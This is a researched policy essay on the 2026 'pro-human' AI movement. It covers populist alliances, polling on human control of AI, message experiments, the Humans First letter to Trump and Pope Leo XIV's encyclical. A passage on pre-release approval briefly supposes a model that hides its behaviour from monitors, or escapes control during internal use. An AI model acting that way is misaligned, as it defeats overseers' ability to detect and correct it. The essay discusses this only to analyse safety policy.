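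| Laws that make layoffs harder | Reduce demand for AI, and so the money available to develop it | They don't restrict AI research inside laboratories | Moderate, because they delay useful automation |
| Ban on driverless trucks | Hardly at all | Truck software is narrow | High if driverless trucks prevent accidents |
| Cap on computing for a single system | Stops the largest training runs directly | Better algorithms weaken it | Low for most uses |

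The data-centre halt is the most powerful of the populist measures, because training a frontier model takes so much computing. But Bostrom warns that algorithms and chips might keep improving during a pause, so capabilities would jump when it ended and people would have less time to adapt.

The conditions for ending a halt therefore matter. Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in Berkeley in February 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, so he had heard the argument about superintelligence from two of its best-known advocates. Yet the halt he and Ocasio-Cortez proposed that spring was to last until Congress protected workers, consumers and the environment, which Congress could do before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence.

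Local opposition to data centres has even less to do with control. In *On the new Luddism*, the commentator John Aziz, who defends the centres' economic benefits, finds that the public worries mostly about resources and, to a lesser extent, about costs and the quality of life nearby. A company could satisfy many residents by paying for its own power station or building somewhere else, and still train the same model.

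The grievance about jobs is serious in its own right. In spring 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported that Meta planned to dismiss more than 15,000 people, about a fifth of its staff, and that the payments company Block had cut its workforce by 40%. It also noted an argument that companies exaggerate AI's role in such cuts to please investors. But a law against layoffs would not stop the automation that most worries safety advocates, the use of AI to design more capable AI, because a laboratory could hand over that work without dismissing anyone.

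Alex McCoy, who leads left-wing outreach at Humans First, replies that jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres are "symptoms" of a single disease. In his interview with Transformer, he described the disease as a group of unaccountable billionaires trying to concentrate power in their companies. That account explains why a trade unionist and a safety advocate might oppose the same company. However, a government could take over the laboratories, remove the billionaires and still lose control of what it built. McCoy's account fits passive loss of control better, since a country that hands more and more work to machines may find it hard to take back decisions.

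### Will the allies' language change the policy?

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that too few people will join a movement over loss of control alone, so organisers will recruit people who care about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies. These recruits will want simple, fixed demands, but the policies that would reduce the danger keep changing. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be campaigning for something unworkable.

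Leicht adds that members could not easily see whether they were succeeding, because nobody can measure reductions in extinction risk the way road-safety campaigners count deaths. Counting deaths lets those campaigners move from seat belts to speed limits without losing sight of their purpose. He expects members to keep pressing outdated demands or turn to more popular causes, while politicians satisfy a general wish for "AI regulation" with laws that don't make AI safer.

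This argument does not depend on the allies being wrong about technology, since people with sensible views on employment could still change what the movement asks for. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, disagree with many potential allies about technology but think everyone can still unite behind a shutdown.

The best evidence for the alliance comes from Leicht himself. In 2025, 99 US senators voted down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and he gives much of the credit to popular opposition channelled through Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks the opposition worked because it looked genuine, and he warned that funding a movement would let opponents dismiss such support as artificial. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* has since made the accusation he warned about, calling Humans First part of a fake grassroots movement and naming the Future of Life Institute as a collaborator.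 This does not show that legislators believe the accusation.

His alternative also involves allies, but in separate organisations for particular groups, such as young people, workers or artists. He praises Encode, a youth group that has worked on both AI safety and laws against child sexual abuse material. The pro-human coalition partly follows this advice, because its unions and churches have their own members and causes, but it departs from the advice by gathering them under a single label with a safety organisation as host.

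Supporters of the alliance reply that safety advocates need allies. In Seismic Foundation research cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. McCoy argues that Congress will legislate anyway, and that whoever brings an organised constituency will shape the result. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, says advocates must take "side roads to get to the destination". On the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that different worries lead to similar policies, especially limits on the power of a tiny elite. It also warns that safety advocates sound condescending when they correct people's mistakes about data centres but ignore the companies' indifference to nearby residents.

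Others on the forum see a change on the safety side as well. According to *The current AI strategic landscape*, safety advocates now take more interest in social problems they used to play down, and AI ethics researchers are moving closer to the safety advocates. But Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, communities opposing data centres and researchers studying superintelligence.

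Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute presents the variety as a strength. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he said AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". According to the same article, the new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee quoted in the article, sees a risk that safety advocates will become "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose measures that would hurt them. Advocates who avoid populists and rely on insiders may therefore also see their demands shift in the companies' favour.

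The alliance is probably better at blocking laws than at writing them. The senators who rejected the ban on state laws did not have to agree on what the states should do. Getting Congress to pass a measure such as independent review of highly autonomous systems would take years of support from groups whose members have more immediate concerns. If a teachers' union spent its own money and influence on that measure, even when a child-safety bill was easier to pass, Leicht's prediction would look much weaker.

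## What polls and experiments show about how the public hears the message

Leicht expects people recruited through worries about jobs to change what a safety movement asks for, and McCoy expects them to make Congress listen. Both predictions depend on what people mean when they agree that humans should control AI. Large majorities of Americans do agree, but it is much less clear whether they are thinking of a system that resists shutdown or a manager who replaces them with software.

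### The institute's poll of February 2026

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely US voters through web panels on 19 and 20 February 2026, two weeks before it released the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Respondents first read six pairs of opposing statements and chose the statement in each pair that they agreed with more. The table condenses the wording in the institute's *AI Principles* (2026).

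| Subject | Statement A | Statement B | Chose A | Chose B | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | AI "must stay under human control", with a dependable off-switch and honest builders | AI "should run with more independence", because mandatory oversight slows progress | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Power | No monopolies, widely shared benefits, and public guidance of big decisions | Top AI will concentrate because it is expensive to build, and policy should not punish size | 69% | 16% | 15% |
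| Relationships | AI should not replace family, friends, faith and community, and children need extra protection | AI may be a tutor, coach or companion for users who want one | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Freedom | No legal rights for AI, strong rights over personal data, and no tricks or pressure | Innovation by default, with regulation "only after clear harm is shown" | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Liability | Builders answer for the harm AI causes, under clear standards and real oversight | Punish negligence and fraud, but protect builders who act in good faith | 72% | 15% | 13% |
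| Overall | "AI should serve people, not replace them" | AI progress "should move fast", and markets should decide what works | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The Future of Life Institute reported that 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose Statement A from the overall pair of statements.

Respondents then rated the declaration's principles one at a time. According to the institute's results, 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI systems, and 83% supported a mechanism for prompt shutdown. In the press release for the declaration, Hardin wrongly named the two most popular principles as that humanity must remain in control of AI, with 83% agreement, and that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, with 77%.

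The prohibition on superintelligence had 69% agreement, the lowest figure for any single principle in the institute's summary. Only 45% agreed strongly, compared with 69% for the shutdown mechanism, and 24% were not sure. Voters were noticeably less certain about the prohibition, the boldest measure against loss of control, than about the shutdown mechanism, which sounds like something any machine should have.

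The institute concluded that voters prefer a future that is "pro-human in nature". None of the six pairs contains the word "pro-human", though, so the answers measure what people think of the principles but not how they react to the label.

The institute gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. A margin of error describes the luck of the draw. If pollsters kept drawing random samples of the same size, about 95% of their results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the largest margin is

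1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*),

which is 3.1 points when *n* is 1,004. The institute's margin is larger, presumably because it weighted the answers to match the electorate, and weighting makes a sample less precise. A margin of 4.7 points corresponds to a simple random sample of about 435 people. The margin also shrinks as a result moves away from 50%, so for the 83% figure it is about 3.5 points. That leaves no doubt about a large majority, but it is too imprecise to rank an 83% principle against an 85% one.

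Sampling error is only one of the ways a poll can be wrong. People who sign up for web panels may differ from people who don't. The institute tried to catch careless respondents with questions about fictional politicians and policies, and gave less weight to those who failed, but weighting can't correct for the wording of a question.

### How the choice of alternative changes the answer

When people choose between two statements, their answers reflect dislike of one as well as support for the other. Someone who hates the idea that markets should decide what works will pick "AI should serve people", whatever they think about data rights. Statement A on control also combines at least four claims, about delegation, understanding, shutdown and honesty, and a voter can choose it because of just one. Many of the 77% might have hesitated if Statement B had been "People should control AI, but a driver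 should not be able to override a car's emergency brakes."

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a polling group that favours regulation, suggests how much support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. The institute questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels in June and compared some of the same policies with different alternatives. Voters preferred a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe to no regulation, by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban, by 66% to 21%. Support for the ban therefore fell by 42 points when voters had a moderate option. Support for banning local data centres also fell, from 57% to 38%, when they had one.

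None of the Future of Life Institute's six pairs offered a moderate option, so the 80% support for the overall statement is good evidence that voters reject a fast, lightly regulated race, but weak evidence that they prefer the declaration to, say, a law requiring safety tests.

The AI Policy Institute also asked the same voters about three statements on loss of control. Of these voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful systems, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure it is addressed, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. The statements described the danger plainly, so voters don't need softer language to agree. But respondents saw no opposing argument, and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them.

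The finding that 82% wanted to hold back smarter-than-human AI can be consistent with the finding that only 21% preferred a ban to standards. The ban would have stopped every system more powerful than today's, including many that would be less capable than people. The standards also required companies to prevent AI from evading human control, so a voter who shared Aguirre's fears could reasonably have chosen them.

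The Future of Life Institute polled Republican voters in May 2026, as Trump was considering an order on voluntary testing of advanced models. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that 79% favoured government safety testing before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. Blocking is the stronger measure, but the question about it stipulated that the model was a threat, which gave respondents little reason to object. Kahn reported neither the sample size nor the exact wording. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 72% of Republicans supported mandatory safety testing before release, so the Future of Life Institute's 79% is plausible, if a little high.

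### What independent pollsters found

The best check comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 24 and 28 September 2026. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

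This is close to the Future of Life Institute's figures, even though AP-NORC didn't offer respondents an unattractive alternative. So the one-sided pairs probably didn't create the majority for human control. But about as many people gave the same importance to protecting workers. Someone who wants both doesn't have to decide which one "pro-human" refers to, and the answers don't show which they would give up.

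Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want human control, but Democrats were more alarmed about AI. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought development was too fast. In a September survey, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The declaration's organisers can fairly call human control a bipartisan aim, though Republicans who endorse it may see it as much less urgent than Democrats do.

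The survey results on age also conflict. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The surveys used different questions and panels, so it would be unwise to design a campaign for the young or the old based on either result.

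Pew Research Center has asked US adults the same question about AI since 2021. In its June 2026 survey of 3,488 people, 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). The largest increase in concern came much earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and safety advocates had not yet adopted the "pro-human" label. As the label spread between June 2025 and June 2026, concern rose by two points, which is within sampling error. The label had not visibly increased the share of people who were concerned, though it may have changed what they worried about or wanted done.

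Most of the public had also accepted the claim that AI companies want to replace people. In a May 2026 CBS News poll (CBS News, 2026), 78% said AI companies were trying to encourage replacing human workers with AI, and the same share said the companies wanted more power for themselves. However, 71% thought the companies were also trying to make scientific and medical advances. Most Americans therefore seem to think the companies have mixed motives, and "anti-human" would be a crude description of that view.

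### What people mean by control

Asking people to rank their worries gives different results from asking about each worry alone. Existential risk came last in the Seismic Foundation's research, which found that people worried more about job losses and the effect on human relationships, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports, without giving percentages, that voters asked to choose between economic disruption and AI falling out of human control leaned towards economic disruption as the greater worry. Their biggest worry overall was whether they could trust and rely on AI models, followed closely by losing their jobs.

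The same article treats "control" as something people want over their own lives. Workers want to control what they produce and benefit from it, and business leaders want to own the systems and data they use. Whether an AI system gives them this control doesn't determine whether it is dangerous or how easy it is to switch off.

Another common meaning is that a person should make the decision. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 72% of US adults had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, parole, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Between 45% and 54% said AI should have no part in those decisions. The phrase "keeping humans in charge" describes their view well, and an applicant turned down by software has good reason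 to hold it. But a bank could have a loan officer decide every application without making a superintelligence any easier to shut down.

Some people have several of these concerns at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and described lines of self-driving trucks running day and night. He then brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He understood the idea of losing control of AI but was more concerned about his job, and a "pro-human" politician could win his vote by protecting it.

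### The Protect What's Human campaign

The Future of Life Institute launched an advertising campaign on 9 February 2026, ten days before its poll, and said it could spend up to $8 million. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure investment in each state (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements (Cardinal & Pine, *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to ‘protect what’s human’*).

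*'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) quotes passages from the two one-minute advertisements, "Wisdom" and "Hands". In one, presumably "Wisdom", the danger is a childhood spent with software. The narrator wonders whether children will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The narrator adds that no machine can bring up a child, and that people "should have a say" in how AI develops.

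"Hands" is about work, and shows farmers and carpenters as the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that earlier tools never replaced the people who held them. In the lines Hardin quotes, the narrator argues that the people who built the country should also build its future, because machines feel no pride in their labour and cannot give a boy his morals. It closes with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

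The table applies the five reading questions to the passages that Combs, Hardin and Cardinal & Pine quote. The last column covers the opening appeal on the web page for the Future of Life Institute's *Protect what's human* campaign.

| Question | "Wisdom" | "Hands" | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they name AI escaping control? | No | No | Briefly, with the word "uncontrollable" |
| Do they single out superintelligence or highly autonomous systems? | No | No | Only as "increasingly powerful" AI |
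| Do they ask for a measure that would reduce the danger? | No, only for a say | No, only for regulation in general | No, only for readers to sign up and tell others |
| Do they accept AI that people can control? | Unclear | Perhaps, since they praise tools | Unclear |
| Do they object to enhancement or automation as such? | They object to machines in place of parents | They object to machines in place of workers | They object to systems "designed to replace humans" |

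By this test, neither advertisement refers to loss of control. The Future of Life Institute's own description, which Iowa voters would find only on the website, is closer to its original purpose. It says the campaign seeks regulation to keep AI "safe and under our control".

The campaign's spokespeople used the word "control" differently too. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, said that people urgently needed to put AI "back under human control before it's too late". She was talking about technology in children's lives, though a safety advocate could say the same about superintelligence. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that companies were aiming to replace humans in jobs and as companions, therapists and lovers. He also mentioned risks "to the human race as a whole". He called outside testing before release the bare minimum, and gave the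 example of testing whether a system increases suicidal thoughts.

The choice of themes makes sense if the Seismic Foundation is right about what matters to people. The institute may hope that someone who first hears about AI and children will later listen to an argument about superintelligence. An experiment could test whether concern carries over from one topic to the other.

### Experiments on messages about AI risk

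The largest relevant experiments tested the opposite worry, that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

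The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI could do. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

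The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, they rose by 0.31 points, which might have been due to chance.

The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, they seemed to lower ratings of how much those harms would matter by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run (they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance). In the third, those ratings rose slightly, by 0.11 points, which was well within chance.

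These are good experiments for the question they tested, and safety advocates can cite the results when critics accuse them of changing the subject. But they don't settle the political argument about distraction, because people can rate every danger at nine out of ten while legislatures have limited time and unions have limited budgets. Participants also saw only a handful of headlines once, which is very different from living through a two-year campaign.

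Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together, and found that existential and immediate risks formed separate clusters. Worrying about job losses or bias is therefore a different attitude from worrying about catastrophe. This less prominent result is more awkward for the "pro-human" strategy, because advertisements like "Hands" may increase worry about immediate harms without increasing worry about catastrophe. Participants in all groups also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

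*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions about AI, read a packet of texts and answered again. Some packets described AI systems in human terms and others avoided this. A further "Doomsday" packet emphasised severe, large-scale risks, to check whether one reading session can change opinions at all. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey taken before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. People who go to a talk on AI and extinction are unusual, so even a large change in their views would be a poor guide to how a television audience would respond.

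### How to test the word "pro-human"

No published experiment seems to have tested the label itself, though one would be fairly simple to run. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a pro-human message, a message about loss of control, or nothing. The two messages should be equally long and come from the same speaker. The first might say that AI should serve people and that we need a pro-human future. The second might say that nobody knows how to correct or shut down AI far more capable than we are.

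Everyone would then answer three questions.

- Should governments prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled?
- Should hospitals use AI to help read medical scans, if staff can overrule it and switch it off?
- Should healthy adults be allowed to have brain implants that improve their memory?

Someone who fears only loss of control has a reason to say yes to the first and no particular reason to object to the other two, so the pattern of answers would show how people had understood the message.

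| Effect of the pro-human message, compared with no message | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More support for the prohibition, with no change on scans or implants | People applied the label to dangerous AI |
| More support for the prohibition, and less for scans or implants | People heard a wider objection to technology as well |
| Less support for scans or implants, with no change on the prohibition | The label missed the safety advocates' target |
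| No change on anything | The label has no effect, or one short message is too weak |

A "Doomsday" text like the one in the anthropomorphism experiment would help explain the last result. If even that text changed nobody's mind, the researchers could attribute that to the length of the message. At the end, they should also ask people to say in their own words what danger the speaker had in mind. Assistants who didn't know which message each person had read could sort the replies.

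The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose support for a policy is 50% without a message, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55%. They accept a 5% chance of finding an effect when there is none, which gives the figure 1.96 in the formula. They also want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which gives the figure 0.84. The number needed in each group is

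*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)²

= 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025

≈ 1,560.

Three groups would need about 4,680 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third study. The starting point of 50% is realistic for at least two of the questions. In March 2026, 45% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in health care and 43% expected the reverse (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In the institute's October 2025 poll, 53% considered expanding human capabilities a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

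That calculation covers only one comparison, but three groups answering three questions allow nine. With a strict correction for nine tests, each group would need about 2,600 people. Comparing the two messages could require even larger groups, because both might raise support for the prohibition. If they differed by only 2.5 points, researchers would need roughly 6,260 people in each group, even without the correction.

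A fourth group could read the same text with "responsible" in place of "pro-human", to separate the effect of the word from that of the rest of the message. If this group's answers matched those of the pro-human group, the effect would come from the sentence about serving people, and campaigners could drop the label without weakening the message.

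## A populist letter and a papal encyclical, May 2026

On 15 May 2026 Humans First sent Donald Trump a letter asking him to make companies get government approval for their most powerful AI models before releasing them. On the same day Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity"), his first encyclical, or formal teaching letter, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. News of the Humans First letter came out on 18 May. The Vatican published the encyclical a week later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

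Both texts ask governments to restrain AI companies on behalf of ordinary people. They come from very different institutions, one of which had changed its politics only a month before.

### How Humans First became a conservative group

By May 2025, Joe Allen was summing up his beliefs about AI as "Humans First". That summer he began discussing an organisation with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Allen has never been convinced that AI will lead to collective ruin, but he found the safety advocates' warnings compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if they were exaggerated.

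Zhang and a colleague incorporated the group in California in January 2026, and the Center for AI Safety lent it money to get started. Alex McCoy led the group's left-wing coalition and Amy Kremer led its right-wing one. Kremer had organised some of the first protests of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that began in 2009. She also helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021 that preceded the attack on the Capitol, though she took no part in the attack.

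In March 2026 dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall under the Humans First name. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that Allen represented Trump's supporters and that one of the organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had become known through the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. Exactly a month later the bipartisan experiment ended when Humans First announced that it now consisted of "grassroots conservatives committed to fighting for an America First AI policy", with Kremer as chair.

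Kremer told the Examiner that the joint group had been a great idea in theory, but that in practice the left and the right organise differently and "our lexicon is different". She told Transformer that trust was a related obstacle. Her followers had voted for Trump and the other side's followers disliked him, she said, so a leader with official ties to the other side would lose the confidence of her own. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that "pro-human" will unite the left and the right, because the two halves of Humans First split even though they already shared a slogan and a grievance. Allen, who wanted to stay outside both parties, quit because of the split.

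Transformer suggests another motive. Some conservatives with access to Trump had been calling the group a front for effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on AI safety. Trump tends to distrust organisations friendly with Democrats, so a purely conservative group would have a better chance with him.

The accusation comes mainly from Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier and advises Innovation Council Action on policy. He wrote there that Humans First was a "censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left had disguised to appeal to conservatives. The funding he traces is real. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving and backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024. The Bull Moose Project, an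 America First group, put the effective altruist movement's total spending at $5.9 billion over six years, but that figure covers many kinds of causes, so we can learn almost nothing about Humans First from it.

Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the Center any money for several years, that Humans First had separated from it by the time she joined, and that her group had taken nothing from him. "I'm not for sale," she said. She also told Transformer that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier.

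Her reply is only partly convincing, because the critics are right about where Humans First came from. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, recalled that members of the Center had asked him who could lead the conservative half and that he recommended Kremer at the start of the year. By the summer Humans First had not repaid the Center's loan, and Kremer would not say how large it was.

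Their claim that Humans First's supporters are fake is weaker. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, sent a reporter to a data centre protest that the group co-hosted in Kenilworth, New Jersey. More than 30 people turned up in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. The resident who helped organise it learned only that day who Kremer was. These people were already angry about the data centre, and Humans First gave them a date and a banner to protest under. Whether the government should test frontier models is a separate question, which depends on what the models can do.

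### What the letter asks for

More than 60 people signed the letter, including Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser and about three dozen church leaders. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Michael Toscano, Geoffrey Miller and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute as signers. The signers want an executive order imposing "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" on potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them.

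This is much more specific than most "pro-human" demands, because it identifies the product, when the government would step in, and what power it would have. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, xAI and other companies had already agreed to give the government early access to their best models for national security reviews. The signatories' plan would make these reviews mandatory and let the government block a model's release. Axios reported that even the administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval, as Trump's loyal allies were asking him to do.

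The signatories' reasons are mostly about misuse. They worry about systems that can "assist in designing bioweapons, breaking into critical infrastructure, or manipulating financial markets". The word "assist" implies that in each example the AI is helping a person with a criminal or hostile aim. The Decoder's summary adds election interference, fraud, disinformation, military threats, and companies that have talked of selling their most capable systems to countries with different values. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* adds threats to children, workers and the American "way of life".

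None of the passages these outlets quote or summarise is about a system that resists correction or shutdown. The closest is a complaint that companies are "racing to build increasingly powerful systems" with little accountability, which a reader could take to be about the companies' power.

The signatories compare AI with nuclear materials, which governments control strictly, and with aircraft, which must pass certification. The nuclear comparison suits an argument about misuse, since the controls exist largely to keep the material away from people who would make a bomb. Aircraft inspectors, however, check whether the machine will do what the pilot tells it, even when something has gone wrong, which is close to what safety advocates want checked in AI. Certification is therefore a good analogy for an argument about loss of control, but the signatories use it to support a list of crimes.

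### Would approval on these grounds help with loss of control?

It would help somewhat. A government that can block a model for one reason will have staff, access and legal authority that it could later use for another. Any delay before release also gives researchers more time to find problems they were not looking for.

However, examiners test for what their instructions mention, so an office that Trump had set up to prevent bioweapons and hacking might approve a model that refuses every request for help with a pathogen but hides its behaviour from the people monitoring it. Approval before deployment would also come too late if a model escaped control during months of use inside the company.

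Another letter to Trump that month shows that a group could ask for review on wider grounds. On 11 May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sent the White House advice on overseeing AI models. ARI (2026) proposed several additional areas for potential review, including resource acquisition, autonomous AI research and development, and "high impact internal deployment". A system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources, autonomous AI research could lead to superintelligence, and a review of internal deployment would cover the months before release. ARI also suggested that CAISI, the government's existing testing centre for AI, should at least give technical advice. ARI's list is drier and less suited to a rally than the Humans First letter, but an official could use it to write a test.

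Some of the people who signed the Humans First letter had loss of control in mind. Miller had opened his talk at the National Conservatism conference with extinction, and Van Beek's employer exists largely to prevent it. Kremer, by contrast, told the Examiner that she had joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or kill themselves. McCoy, while he still led the left-wing coalition, argued that such worries could lead people to worry about loss of control too. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he told Transformer, referring to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He may be right about voters, but a president who reads about bioweapons will probably act on that risk rather than on loss of control.

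The letter also appeals to patriotism. Humans First has the tagline "technology should serve humans ... not replace them", nearly the same statement that 80% of voters chose in the Future of Life Institute's February poll. But in the passages meant for Trump, the signatories wrote that America First meant "American strength, American security, and the protection of our people". According to WCBM, they also want America to lead in AI innovation. Someone who fears misuse by foreign enemies can consistently want both tests at home and a lead over China, but that lead is much less reassuring to someone who fears losing control of AI, since an American company could lose control of it too.

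On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. This fell short of the May letter's central demand, which was mandatory testing. The government kept the framework confidential, and on 9 September ARI and other advocates wrote to ask Trump to publish it.

Humans First had shifted its focus to data centres. It held its national day of protest that summer and announced a Tea Party-style bus tour for September. The people in Kenilworth wanted to stop a building, but Kremer was still making the case for AI safety to members of Congress in late July.

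### What Leo XIV writes about AI

The Vatican had covered AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note from two of its departments, in January 2025, but an encyclical has far more authority. The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro says in *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* that the encyclical carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII responded to industrial capitalism and defended workers.

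Leo XIV begins discussing AI itself in paragraph 97, after two chapters on the history and principles of Catholic social teaching and some general remarks on technology. Paragraph 98 reads much like the work of an AI safety advocate. Leo writes that current AI systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'" because developers create a framework in which the intelligence "grows" rather than designing every detail. He adds that everyone, including the developers, has only a limited understanding of how the systems work, and that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

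The argument about loss of control begins from the same fact. If developers grow a system and cannot understand its inner workings, it may be pursuing something they never intended. Leo asks for more scientific research and for moral and spiritual discernment, but he doesn't draw that conclusion.

In paragraph 99 he writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence". He says they have no body, joy, pain or conscience, and "they do not understand what they produce". But he accepts that they often surpass people in speed and computational capacity.

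He then describes AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and asks that someone be accountable for what it does at every stage from design to use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, his paragraph-by-paragraph summary of the encyclical, objects that nobody can trace every decision of an AI system, any more than of a human mind, and that the requirement would in practice prohibit AI from making such decisions. If Mowshowitz is right, the requirement would strongly protect against passive loss of control.

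The sentence most likely to appeal to safety advocates is in paragraph 106, where Leo writes that asking for prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes "a slower pace in adopting AI does not mean opposing progress". He also wants robust laws, independent oversight and informed users. But "adopting" refers to what hospitals, employers and governments do with AI once it exists, so a country could adopt AI slowly while a laboratory inside it built a superintelligence as fast as it could.

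In paragraph 107, Leo discusses "so-called" alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. He says that making AI more moral will not do "if that morality is determined by a few". He wants open discussion of the values that companies build into their systems, and politics capable of "slowing things down when everything is accelerating". Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) interprets this as an allusion to companies such as Anthropic that have written ethical constitutions for their models.

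Leo's question is a good one because an AI that faithfully served one company's idea of virtue would give that company enormous influence. But the question assumes the company can give the system its values. Safety advocates fear that nobody can yet do this reliably, in which case neither a few people nor a whole democracy would determine the system's goals.

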